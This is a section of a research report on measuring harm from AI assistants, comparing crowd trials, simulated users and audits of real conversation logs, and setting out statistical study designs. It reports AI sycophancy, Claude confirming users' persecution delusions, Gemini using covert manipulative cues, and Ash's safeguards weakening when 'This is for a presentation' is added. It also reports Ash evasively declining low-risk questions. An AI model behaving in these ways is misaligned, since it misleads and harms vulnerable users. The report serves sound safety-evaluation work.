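It's not obvious whether having more at stake makes people safer. Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage may check an assistant's advice more carefully than someone imagining the decision, or may be desperate enough to accept whatever it suggests. Imaginary problems may also exaggerate an effect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery shifted people about twice as far when they imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel as when they discussed their own. However, the two experiments differed in other ways. For example, the imaginary quarrels came with a single prewritten reply instead of a conversation.

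Luettgau and colleagues found that people with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the assistant's advice, but 62 per cent of them still said they had. How often people followed advice did not depend on whether the advice was trivial or consequential. So people with serious problems may be a little more careful, but a developer shouldn't count on them to ignore bad advice. Few of the problems were emergencies, and the trial avoided studying people in crisis.

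Assigned subjects can make it easier to find a difference between a flattering assistant and a neutral one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, for example, wrote 16 prompts about doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where an assistant that simply agreed could do damage. But such prompts make risky situations much more common than they are in ordinary use, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often flattery normally does harm. When people choose their own subjects, the conversations may rarely give an assistant the chance to do anything unsafe, which could explain the many ties on safety in Petrova and colleagues' study.

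Finding people who have the relevant problem is expensive. Cheng and colleagues had to turn away about half of the people they recruited. A developer can reduce the cost by first comparing versions of an assistant on assigned topics, then testing the most worrying difference on people with a problem of their own.

### Which harms a single session can test

One session is enough to study harms that happen during the conversation and that researchers can check immediately, such as the assistant insulting someone, talking them into staking money or convincing them of something false. For claims about lasting beliefs or later decisions, researchers also need to contact people again, preferably more than once, because an effect may fade or appear only when people act on the advice.

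Testing whether safeguards fail late in a conversation requires a long conversation but not necessarily a long study. A participant could reach a hundred turns with the assistant in an afternoon. Twenty short chats on separate days wouldn't test this, particularly if the assistant started afresh each time, as it did in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' trial.

Studying dependence, loneliness and withdrawal from friends requires repeated use over weeks, a comparison group and a measure of what people do when they aren't being paid. Finding no sign of these harms in a single session is almost no evidence that the assistant is safe, because Kirk and colleagues found little or no change after one conversation in several outcomes that changed over a month. A worrying result from one session is more useful, since it gives researchers a reason to run a longer trial.

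The gradual reinforcement of false beliefs is even harder to study. In one session, researchers can see whether an assistant challenges a participant who says the neighbours are spying on them, but not whether months of agreement would turn a suspicion into a delusion. None of the trials in the table tested this, and even a month may be too short to observe it.

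## Comparing crowd results with simulated users and real conversations

The two main alternatives to a crowd evaluation are simulated users and logs of real conversations, and their results don't always agree. Researchers can rarely keep participants in a study for more than a few weeks, but simulated users can hold thousands of long conversations overnight, and an assistant's logs may already contain months of conversations with the people a developer is worried about.

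### Simulated customers are easier to serve

In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people from Prolific who played the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

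The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, completing up to 77.8 per cent. It did worse with four models trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the task instructions badly.

Part of the reason is probably how the simulated customers wrote. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, and 15 per cent of people's messages were polite, compared with 49 per cent of GPT-4o's. A person might say only that they needed help with a return, while a simulated customer supplied a name, an email address and an order number at once. When something went wrong, people complained, whereas simulated customers tended to try another approach. The researchers counted these habits with word lists and text patterns, so the percentages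 are approximate.

Simulated users also gave generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than participants did on human-likeness, by 1.11 points on a short scale, and on willingness to use it again. Its ratings of task completion were slightly lower than theirs.

The participants' verdicts weren't necessarily right either. They rated 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check as successful. An agent can fail the check by solving a problem in an unexpected way, or by correctly refusing a request that company policy forbids. But participants can't see the shop's database, so they may be satisfied even when the agent has returned the wrong item.

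A smaller study found that success rates with simulated customers were too high on some tasks and too low on others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer three times out of five, it succeeded with Americans 39 per cent of the time. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with Americans 31 per cent of the time. The second difference is partly due to selecting tasks with a success rate of zero, since any change from zero has to be an increase.

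The overall difference was modest. The American average was 45.2 per cent, compared with a simulated average of 50 per cent, which Seshadri and colleagues fixed by picking three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty. But the American average combines 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English with 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested with one simulated customer would have missed that the agent served one group worse.

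The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was the main cause of failure in 62.2 per cent of the human conversations and 40 per cent of the simulated ones. Some of the human mistakes may come from the study itself, since a participant can misread the instruction sheet, while a real customer knows which shoes they want to return. Participants may therefore make an agent look worse than it would in a real shop, while simulated customers make it look better.

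### Customers who don't say no

The participants and the simulated customers both had goals that someone else had chosen. A participant told to book a flight won't decide halfway through to stay at home. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) argues that comparing simulated users with such participants can't show whether the simulated users make decisions as real people do.

Chen instead used 2,790 real conversations in which a language model tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At three points in a conversation, a simulator received everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close to buying the customer seemed.

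The simulator imitated eventual buyers well but made people who didn't buy seem too interested. In that second group, 25.1 per cent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones, while 21.9 per cent of the real messages and 40.1 per cent of the simulated ones seemed to show someone considering the purchase. When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, its messages became more realistic on average, but its buyers became too reluctant. The true gap may be larger, because the method compares only messages and doesn't count it when a customer stops replying.

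This error can make a safety test overstate or understate risk. After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45 per cent of real ones, so a test on simulated customers would exaggerate how well pressure works. Simulated customers would also rarely refuse, so the test could miss an assistant that keeps pressing people after they have said no.

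Whether the user is simulated or real can also change how the assistant behaves. In Google DeepMind's manipulation research, when Gemini had a covert goal but was not told to manipulate, it used manipulative cues about two and a half times as often with simulated users as with people discussing policy.

### Patients with every symptom

Simulated patients appeal to developers of mental health assistants because it is hard to justify letting an untested assistant talk to someone in distress. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in standard questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score.

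People with the same depression score can have different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. On a nine-question depression scale, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10 to 15 per cent of the questions, but models simulating patients did so at most 4.5 per cent of the time. Two real people also differed three to nine times as much as two simulated patients from the same model. An assistant could therefore treat every depressed person as having every symptom and still do well in tests with simulated patients.

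Paid role-players may be better stand-ins for patients than language models are. In a study of post-traumatic symptoms, students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same score, while language models did so at most 0.37 times as often. However, only 39 students faked an injury. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

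Better training can make simulated users sound human. In *TRACER* (2026), judges read pairs of conversations and tried to identify the one with a real user. They were right more than 98 per cent of the time when a general-purpose model had played the other user, but only 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when the simulator had been trained to simulate users. This doesn't address Chen's objection, because a simulated customer who politely asks about the price sounds human, and only someone who knows that the real customer lost interest can see the mistake.

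Simulated users seem more dependable for ranking assistants than for measuring how well any one of them does. *KlinikeBench* (2026), which tests language models in the role of doctor, found that changing the model that played the patient shifted the scores but left the overall order broadly similar. The winner changed, however, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when an OpenAI model played the patient to a tie between two Anthropic models when an Anthropic model did. This could be chance, since each test used new conversations, but developers would be wise not to let their own models play the user.

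Zhou and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise. Researchers would compare assistants widely with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking holds.

### What 20,000 conversations with Ash revealed

The users in an assistant's logs are real, but it is hard to find the few conversations that matter and to interpret them.

Ash is a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. If a user seems at risk of suicide or self-harm, its language model should offer crisis resources such as a hotline number. Separate safety software also monitors the user's messages and can display a banner with similar resources. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) checked 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025 to see whether users at risk received help from the model or the banner.

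An LLM judge flagged 800 conversations. The safety software had already detected 456 of them, so psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The model had offered crisis resources in 77 of those, but not in the other three, which all involved self-harm rather than suicide. Not all three were clear failures. In one, for example, Ash had persuaded the user to contact another person, though it gave no hotline number.

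Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38 per cent, or three in 800. That seems too low, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. If all 456 conversations detected by the software involved a real risk, the rate was three in 536, or 0.56 per cent. If many of those 456 were false alarms, the rate was higher. Where the software had missed a real risk, the model also failed in three of 80 cases, or 3.75 per cent.

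The judge could have missed cases too, so the psychologists read another 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved a risk, and Ash offered crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that such failures occur in at most 0.5 per cent of all conversations. A developer will also want to know how often Ash fails someone at risk, but six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

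The researchers also tested Ash on four published test sets. Two were too easy to be informative, because Ash and the general-purpose models responded safely nearly every time. On a third, a set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2 per cent of Ash's replies contained potentially harmful content, compared with 18 to 52 per cent for six general-purpose models. Ash's rate on the self-harm prompts rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent when the researchers added "This is for a presentation" to them.

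The gap between 6.2 per cent and 0.38 per cent does not show that test sets exaggerate the danger, because the two figures measure different things. The test measured how often the model by itself produced harmful content in reply to prompts written to provoke it. The audit measured how often the whole product, including the safety software, failed to provide crisis resources in ordinary use. If Ash had given harmful advice alongside a hotline number, the audit would have counted the conversation as a success.

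The fourth test set measured how directly models answer questions about suicide, and it revealed a different weakness that the audit's count of missing hotline numbers could not. When asked questions that clinicians had rated very low-risk, Ash gave a direct answer only about 5 per cent of the time, while three GPT-5 models always did. Ash's evasiveness may be cautious or merely unhelpful.

The logs contained language that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user used shapes and colours as a private code for self-harm and for how close they were to doing it. The safety software missed the coded messages, but the model interpreted them correctly and offered help.

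### How often Claude and ChatGPT meet serious trouble

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published analysis of possible harm in an assistant's conversations. It looked for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The term covers false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't really the person's own, and actions that go against the person's values.

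Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, such as confirming a delusion. It occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. In 0.048 per cent, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, such as acting on it.

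Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that wasn't severe. False alarms can also substantially inflate the measured rate of such a rare event. If the true rate were 0.05 per cent, wrongly flagging three harmless conversations in 10,000 would raise the measured rate to about 0.08 per cent.

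Some false alarms certainly occurred. Among the conversations flagged because the user treated Claude as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse: the user demanded that Claude call them "Master". The first step also missed cases, discarding about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but it assumes that false alarms don't outnumber missed cases.

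In the logs, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, just as Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the assistant that flattered them. The logs also contain conversations that a typical crowd session is too short to produce. In one group of severe cases, Claude spent roughly 30 to 50 exchanges or more confirming people's belief that they were being persecuted, while their stories grew more elaborate.

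In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share hadn't changed, at least 1.5 million people a week would have been having such conversations.

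| Source | What they counted | Rate | How they found it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamatis and colleagues | Possible suicide or self-harm risk, no crisis resources | 0.38% of flagged conversations | LLM judge, then psychologists | The study's psychologists; transcripts are private |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential distortion of reality | 0.076% of conversations | Two Claude models | Prompts are public, conversations private |
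| Sharma and colleagues | Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% of conversations | Two Claude models | As above |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | OpenAI's detection system | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | OpenAI's detection system | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | OpenAI's detection system | OpenAI |

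These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. If one user in 1,000 has a single worrying conversation in a week and everyone has ten conversations, the rate is 0.1 per cent of users but 0.01 per cent of conversations. Four of the rows also describe the state of the users rather than anything the assistant did wrong. Rates also depend on what people use the assistant for. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. A companion app could therefore have a far higher rate than Claude without behaving any worse in similar conversations.

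OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases. Its figures also allow a rare comparison between test sets and real use. After an update to GPT-5, the share of unsatisfactory replies on a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent. In real use, the company estimated a reduction of 65 per cent. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94 per cent on the test set and about 80 per cent in real use, and for self-harm they were 61 and 65 per cent. All three test sets correctly showed that the model had improved, but two overstated how much.

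OpenAI reports how much bad replies fell in real use but not the underlying rates, so outsiders can't tell how often ChatGPT still replied badly. Even people with access to the conversations might disagree about that, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs have no randomly assigned comparison group, which makes it hard to tell why a pattern changed. In conversations on which Claude users left feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025, particularly after May, around when Anthropic released new models. The new models may have been responsible, but different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust Claude more. A crowd evaluation that randomly assigned people to the old or new model could separate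 the effect of the models from the other two explanations.

Records of real conversations also end when the person closes the chat, so they may not show what the person does next. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 real sessions with an online symptom checker. The data showed whether users intended to seek care, but not whether they did. Users had also chosen between a questionnaire and a chatbot, so any difference between the two groups may have existed beforehand. Crowd studies often measure intentions rather than actions too. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that research on whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice relies largely on what they say they intend to do.

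Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so they could not track how a person's beliefs changed over months. Crowd evaluations are also worst at detecting this kind of gradual harm. Researchers could look for it in existing logs, but they would have to link each person's conversations and ask how that person was doing.

Consent affects who appears in the data. Stamatis and colleagues could use only conversations from people who had agreed to share them for research. People who hide suicidal thoughts from their family may be less likely to agree, and Ash may do better or worse with them than with people who do agree.

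Finally, the company decides who sees the logs and which results to publish. *Beyond Simulations* has six authors, four of whom work for Slingshot AI, and *Who's in Charge?* has four, two of whom work for Anthropic. A company may also be unable to keep up with its own logs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group overwhelmed by the disturbing messages it had to review.

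Users can donate their own chats to researchers without going through the company. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. According to *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), which reused the data, 19 people supplied 391,562 messages. That is enough to study in detail how such conversations develop, but the sample can't show how common they are because everyone in it had already reported harm.

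### Which source to believe

When simulated users and participants disagree about how people react, the participants' reactions are usually better evidence, provided they paid attention and the task gave them a reason to care. Logs are better than either for estimating how often something happens in real use, as long as people have checked a random sample of the conversations that the classifier did not flag. But if the logs suggest that an assistant is making people worse off and a good randomised trial finds no such effect, the trial is stronger evidence about cause, at least for the kinds of people and length of use it covered.

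| Source | What it catches that the others miss | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd evaluation | Whether the assistant changed people's beliefs, feelings or decisions | Rare harms, people in crisis, effects of long use |
| Simulated users | Failures in rare or dangerous situations, before release and without risk to anyone | Whether a real person would be persuaded, confused or hurt, or would simply leave |
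| Real conversations | How often problems arise in actual use, including among people whom no study would recruit | What caused them, what the person did next, and anyone whose data researchers can't use |

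## Study designs that could support a safety claim

Developers usually base a safety claim on a study that found no harm, but a harmful assistant can produce the same results as a safe one if participants don't read the replies, the session is too short or the questionnaire measures the wrong thing. These mistakes usually hide effects, so a developer who hopes to find no harm has much less reason to avoid them than a researcher who hopes to find an effect.

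A convincing study therefore has to show that it could have detected harm, and that any harm it missed is small enough to accept.

### Positive controls

Drug researchers face a similar problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set amount. Suppose patients improve equally on a new antidepressant and an established one. The drugs may work equally well, or the patients may have recovered without help from either. Researchers can address this by adding a third group that takes a placebo. If patients improve more on the established drug than on the placebo, the trial was able to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one.

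A safety study needs a positive control, which is a group that uses a deliberately worse assistant. If the study can't distinguish the worse assistant from an ordinary one, a good result for the new assistant is very weak evidence that it is safe.

The explicitly steered model in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* was a good positive control for the LLM judge, which found far more manipulative cues. It was a poor one for effects on people, because outcomes in the two steered policy groups did not differ significantly. The extra manipulation may have had no effect, or it may have had one that the study failed to detect.

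The steered models would have been more useful if another group had talked to ordinary Gemini, which had no hidden goal. In finance, the steered models changed people's choices much more than the cards did, so the measures could detect influence. If ordinary Gemini had not changed people's choices there, that would have been real evidence in its favour. In health, the steered models had little or no advantage over the cards, so the same result for ordinary Gemini would have been much less reassuring.

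*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* comes closer to a proper positive control. Kirk and colleagues found that when the week's conversations ended, the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder than the relationship-avoiding ones did, by about six points on a 100-point scale. But attachment was highest with the moderately relationship-seeking version and lower with the most extreme one, which people liked less. A developer who picked the most extreme version, expecting it to do the most harm, would have had a weaker positive control, which is a reason to try several versions in a pilot.

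How researchers make the assistant worse also matters. Kirk and colleagues compared altering a model's internal activity with instructing a model to behave in a certain way. When simulated users asked for a different conversational style, the instructed models moved about four points on a ten-point scale, while the altered ones moved less than a quarter of a point. Participants could therefore undo the instructed behavior by asking for a different style, and the model would no longer work as a positive control. But outside researchers can't alter the internals of a closed model, and their alteration also made the model more sycophantic, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single trait.

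The positive control should be about as harmful as the smallest harm the developer wants to rule out. A study that can detect an assistant that insults its users might still miss one that gradually discourages them from seeing their friends.

### Deciding in advance how much harm is acceptable

A study that finds no significant difference between two assistants may still not rule out a harmful difference. In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin, the largest difference they would accept, before collecting data. The new assistant passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A safety claim usually requires checking only the harmful side, because it is acceptable for the new assistant to be better.

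Two results from Kirk and colleagues show how testing against a margin differs from an ordinary significance test. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ measurably in their effect on emotional health after a month, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This result would pass with a margin of 0.1. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11. That difference is statistically significant, yet it would pass with a margin of 0.2 and fail with one of 0.1. A developer who chose the margin after seeing the result could therefore decide whether it passed.

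The word-game trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, retained its participants unusually well, and both groups did their daily task on about 6.6 days a week. But it tested only whether the groups differed significantly in loneliness. To use the result as evidence of safety, a developer would need the confidence interval for the difference and a margin to compare it with.

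Small margins require large studies. For an 80 per cent chance of passing when the two assistants are really the same, each group needs about

15.7 / margin²

people, with the margin in standard deviations. That is about 390 people per group for a margin of 0.2, and about 1,570 for a margin of 0.1.

Many existing studies are much smaller. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about human uplift studies, which test how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, a study that found no difference still could not rule out a true difference of 0.37 standard deviations.

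*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering an equivalence test when researchers expect little or no effect. But its advice to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better information could mislead a developer looking for harm, because that effect is several times larger than the differences in emotional health that Kirk and colleagues measured.

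It also recommends a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This helps prevent researchers from reporting effects that don't exist, but it makes real harm easier to miss. With 400 people in each group, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations falls from about 80 to 50 per cent. A developer should apply the stricter standard to its own safety claim by requiring a wider confidence interval to fit inside the margin.

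### How many conversations can rule out a rare harm

A claim that harm is rare needs a different calculation. If harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p*, with 95 per cent confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large *n*, it is about

3 / *n*

A thousand conversations without harm show that the rate of harm is below about 0.3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 such conversations.

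A study that finds one harmful conversation is still usable, but the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or about 6.3/*n* if it finds two. A developer should allow for this, because even a fairly safe assistant will probably fail a test that permits no harm. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, there is a 78 per cent chance of at least one harmful conversation in 30,000. The true rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000 for an 80 per cent chance of finding none.

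The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, which is wrong if each person has several. Someone who tells the assistant about an eating disorder on Monday may well mention it again on Tuesday. The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs. With *m* conversations per person and a correlation of *r* between them, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

If 200 people each have five conversations, and the correlation between conversations by the same person is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The thousand conversations then provide as much information as about 556 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 to about 0.54 per cent.

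At that correlation, no number of conversations with one person provides more information than five independent ones. Suppose 2,000 people each have 20 conversations in a month-long trial. Treating all 40,000 as independent would give a limit of 0.0075 per cent, but the correct limit is about 0.036 per cent, nearly five times as high. To estimate the rate of a rare harm, it is usually better to recruit more people than to have the same people talk for longer, unless the harm appears only after long use.

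A study that found no harm can't show how strongly harms cluster in the same people, so the developer has to assume a correlation or estimate it from a milder, more common problem. The developer should publish the limit for several values of the correlation, since a value of 0.5 would raise the limit in the five-conversation example to 0.9 per cent.

At £12 an hour, the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, 30,000 ten-minute conversations would cost £60,000 in pay, which is not the main obstacle. Reading them at five minutes each would take another 2,500 hours, so a developer would probably use an LLM judge and have people check a random sample. But a limit of one in a million would require three million conversations, and only the logs of a widely used assistant are likely to contain that many.

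### Matching the study to the claim

| | The new assistant is no worse than the old one | Harm occurs in fewer than a set share of conversations | Using the assistant does not change people for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Platform participants, with enough people of each age | Existing users, or people who use similar assistants | Existing users or a probability panel |
| **Conversations** | The same subjects with both assistants | Whatever people bring | Repeated use, mostly on subjects people choose |
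| **Length** | As long as the harm takes to appear | As long as real conversations | Weeks or months, with a later follow-up |
| **Test to pass** | Non-inferiority, plus a positive control | Upper limit below the stated rate | Non-inferiority against a randomised comparison group |

Platform participants are good enough for many comparisons but less suitable for estimating how often harm occurs. A probability panel is usually slower and more expensive, but it gives a developer much better grounds for a claim about the general public.

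A claim about people with severe depression or a history of psychosis needs a separate study, in which clinicians recruit the participants and watch them for signs of getting worse.

Besides checking for inattention and chatbot use, researchers should confirm that participants are who they say they are. An account's history can show that somebody uses the assistant, but it can't rule out that a parent and child share the account. In a clinical study, a clinician's diagnosis is better evidence of a condition than a participant's own report.

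What a study measures should depend on how the assistant might cause harm. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend setting out the suspected causal steps from the model's behaviour to its effect on people, then measuring both the behaviour and the effect. For over-reliance, that means recording what people do when the assistant gives wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can trust a system without relying on it, or the reverse, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

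In most of the reviewed studies, participants made decisions in several steps, which lets researchers compare a person's choice before and after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers also need to include enough wrong advice. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten, someone who accepts all its advice will also be right nine times out of ten, without catching a single mistake.

### What to register and publish

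Before the study starts, the developer should register the claim, the main outcome, the margin and the rules for excluding people. It should also register how it will interpret the result if the positive control fails. If the study can't distinguish the worse assistant from the ordinary one, the result is inconclusive, even if the new assistant appears to do well.

For the main analysis, the trial guidelines recommend comparing everyone as assigned, whether or not they used the assistant as instructed. This keeps the groups comparable, but including people who hardly used the assistant makes a harmful one look more like the alternative. The analysis is therefore cautious when researchers hope to find a difference, but not when they hope to find none. A developer should also estimate the effect on people who used the assistant as intended, and claim success only if both results support it.

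Under the guidelines, researchers should also list possible harms in advance, look for them in the same way in every group, and report all of them, including those that aren't statistically significant. They should treat unequal dropout as a possible sign of harm.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, says that human uplift studies have no established reporting standard and refers researchers to those used in medicine. CONSORT sets out how to report a randomised trial, SPIRIT covers what its protocol should contain, and ICH E9 gives statistical principles, including how to handle missing data. Following them would be a great improvement on current practice. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that it is often hard to tell from a model card whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

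### A worked design for emotional dependence

A developer who wants to claim that its new assistant does not increase emotional dependence must first decide what to compare it with. The scale that Fang and colleagues used covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. People who have never used the chatbot can hardly score high, so almost any assistant would seem to increase dependence compared with no assistant.

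A more precise claim would be that, among adults who already use chatbots, four weeks of daily conversations with the new assistant raise dependence by no more than 0.10 points on a five-point scale, compared with a plain assistant that doesn't try to befriend anyone. The study could have four groups:

| Group | People who finish | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New assistant | 1,000 | The product being tested |
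| Plain assistant | 1,000 | The main comparison |
| Relationship-seeking assistant | 400 | Positive control |
| Word games | 400 | What happens to people's social lives without the assistant |

The plain assistant should stay the same from one release to the next, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed.

Scores in Fang and colleagues' trial had a standard deviation of 0.73 after one week. If scores vary as much in this study, the confidence interval for the main comparison will extend about 0.064 points either side of the estimate. An estimated increase of 0.03 would pass, because the interval would end at 0.094, but an estimated increase of 0.05 would fail even though it would not be statistically significant. If there is no real difference between the two assistants, the new one has about an 86 per cent chance of passing.

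The 0.10-point margin is a judgement about what is acceptable, and it is open to dispute. It is slightly less than the largest difference between voice and text in Fang and colleagues' trial (0.11 points). But an average increase of 0.10 points could mean that everybody became very slightly more dependent, or that one person in 30 went from 1 to 4 on the scale while nobody else changed.

The developer therefore needs a second test, on the share of people who score above 3. If about 5 per cent of people score above 3 with the plain assistant, groups of 1,000 are large enough to rule out an increase of three percentage points. Among a million users, though, an increase of that size would still mean 30,000 more people scoring above 3.

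The positive control group can be smaller, which limits how many people use an assistant that the developer expects to be bad for them. With 400 people, the study has a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase of about 0.12 points over the plain assistant, which is close to the margin. The word-game group answers questions that make sense without a chatbot, such as how lonely people feel and how often they see friends. Its members will probably use other chatbots anyway. The researchers could ask about this at the end instead of forbidding it, and promise that honest answers won't affect pay, much like the "amnesty" some experts suggested to Paskov and colleagues.

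Researchers should measure participants' dependence on their usual chatbot before the trial starts. Fang and colleagues waited a week, and adjusting for a score taken that late could remove an effect that had already appeared. The model must also stay the same throughout the trial. One expert in Paskov and colleagues' paper noticed that a supposedly unchanged model refused more requests after an update.

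Questionnaires are not enough, because people may not recognise their own dependence. Kirk and colleagues let people say goodbye to their assistant, but the results were hard to interpret. People with the most relationship-avoiding version said goodbye surprisingly often, and 15.8 per cent of them felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5 per cent for the other versions. A better test might be to stop paying people after four weeks, leave the assistant available for another two, and record how much they use it. People from the positive control group should get the plain assistant for those two weeks.

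About a tenth of participants will probably drop out if the study keeps people as well as Kirk and colleagues' did. If the study finds exactly no difference between the new and plain assistants, the interval would pass the margin only if dropouts from the new assistant's group were at least about 0.36 points more dependent than the people who stayed. This assumes there is no such difference in the other group. The developer can publish this figure so readers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

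Paying each participant £12 an hour for five hours would cost about £190,000 in total. The study would provide good evidence about the average effect of a month of light use on adults who volunteer for studies. It would not cover children, people in crisis, people who talk to the assistant for hours a day, or dependence that takes a year to develop.

The developer could cover some of this by releasing the new assistant gradually. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies often introduce products in stages anyway, so an experiment need not cost much more. If the developer chose at random which existing users got the new version first, it could compare the two groups' hours of use over several months and invite some of these users to fill in the dependence scale. Choosing users by country or subscription instead would spoil the comparison.

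### Objections from cost and speed

The best published cost figure is $1.9 million, for a more difficult kind of trial. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes this 2025 study of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, which had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks. Its cost is comparable to that of two well-known biology benchmarks, which METR puts at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

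A conversation study doesn't need a laboratory, so it should cost less per participant than the biology trial. Staff may be harder to find than money. The biology trial took four people more than a year, and METR considers a shortage of skilled people the main obstacle to running more trials. It also says that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly easy.

A more serious objection is that large trials are slow. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the releases in between. The trials would show whether the quick tests could be trusted.

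For manipulation, this may not work yet, because Google DeepMind found no reliable link between manipulative cues and their effects on people. METR also limits its proposal to releases a company can largely reverse, which excludes models anyone can download. Dependence is hard to reverse even when the company controls the model, because withdrawing the assistant won't undo attachments people have already formed. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of people distressed by outages or changes to their AI companions. For a companion app, it would be safer to finish the month-long trial before a wide release.

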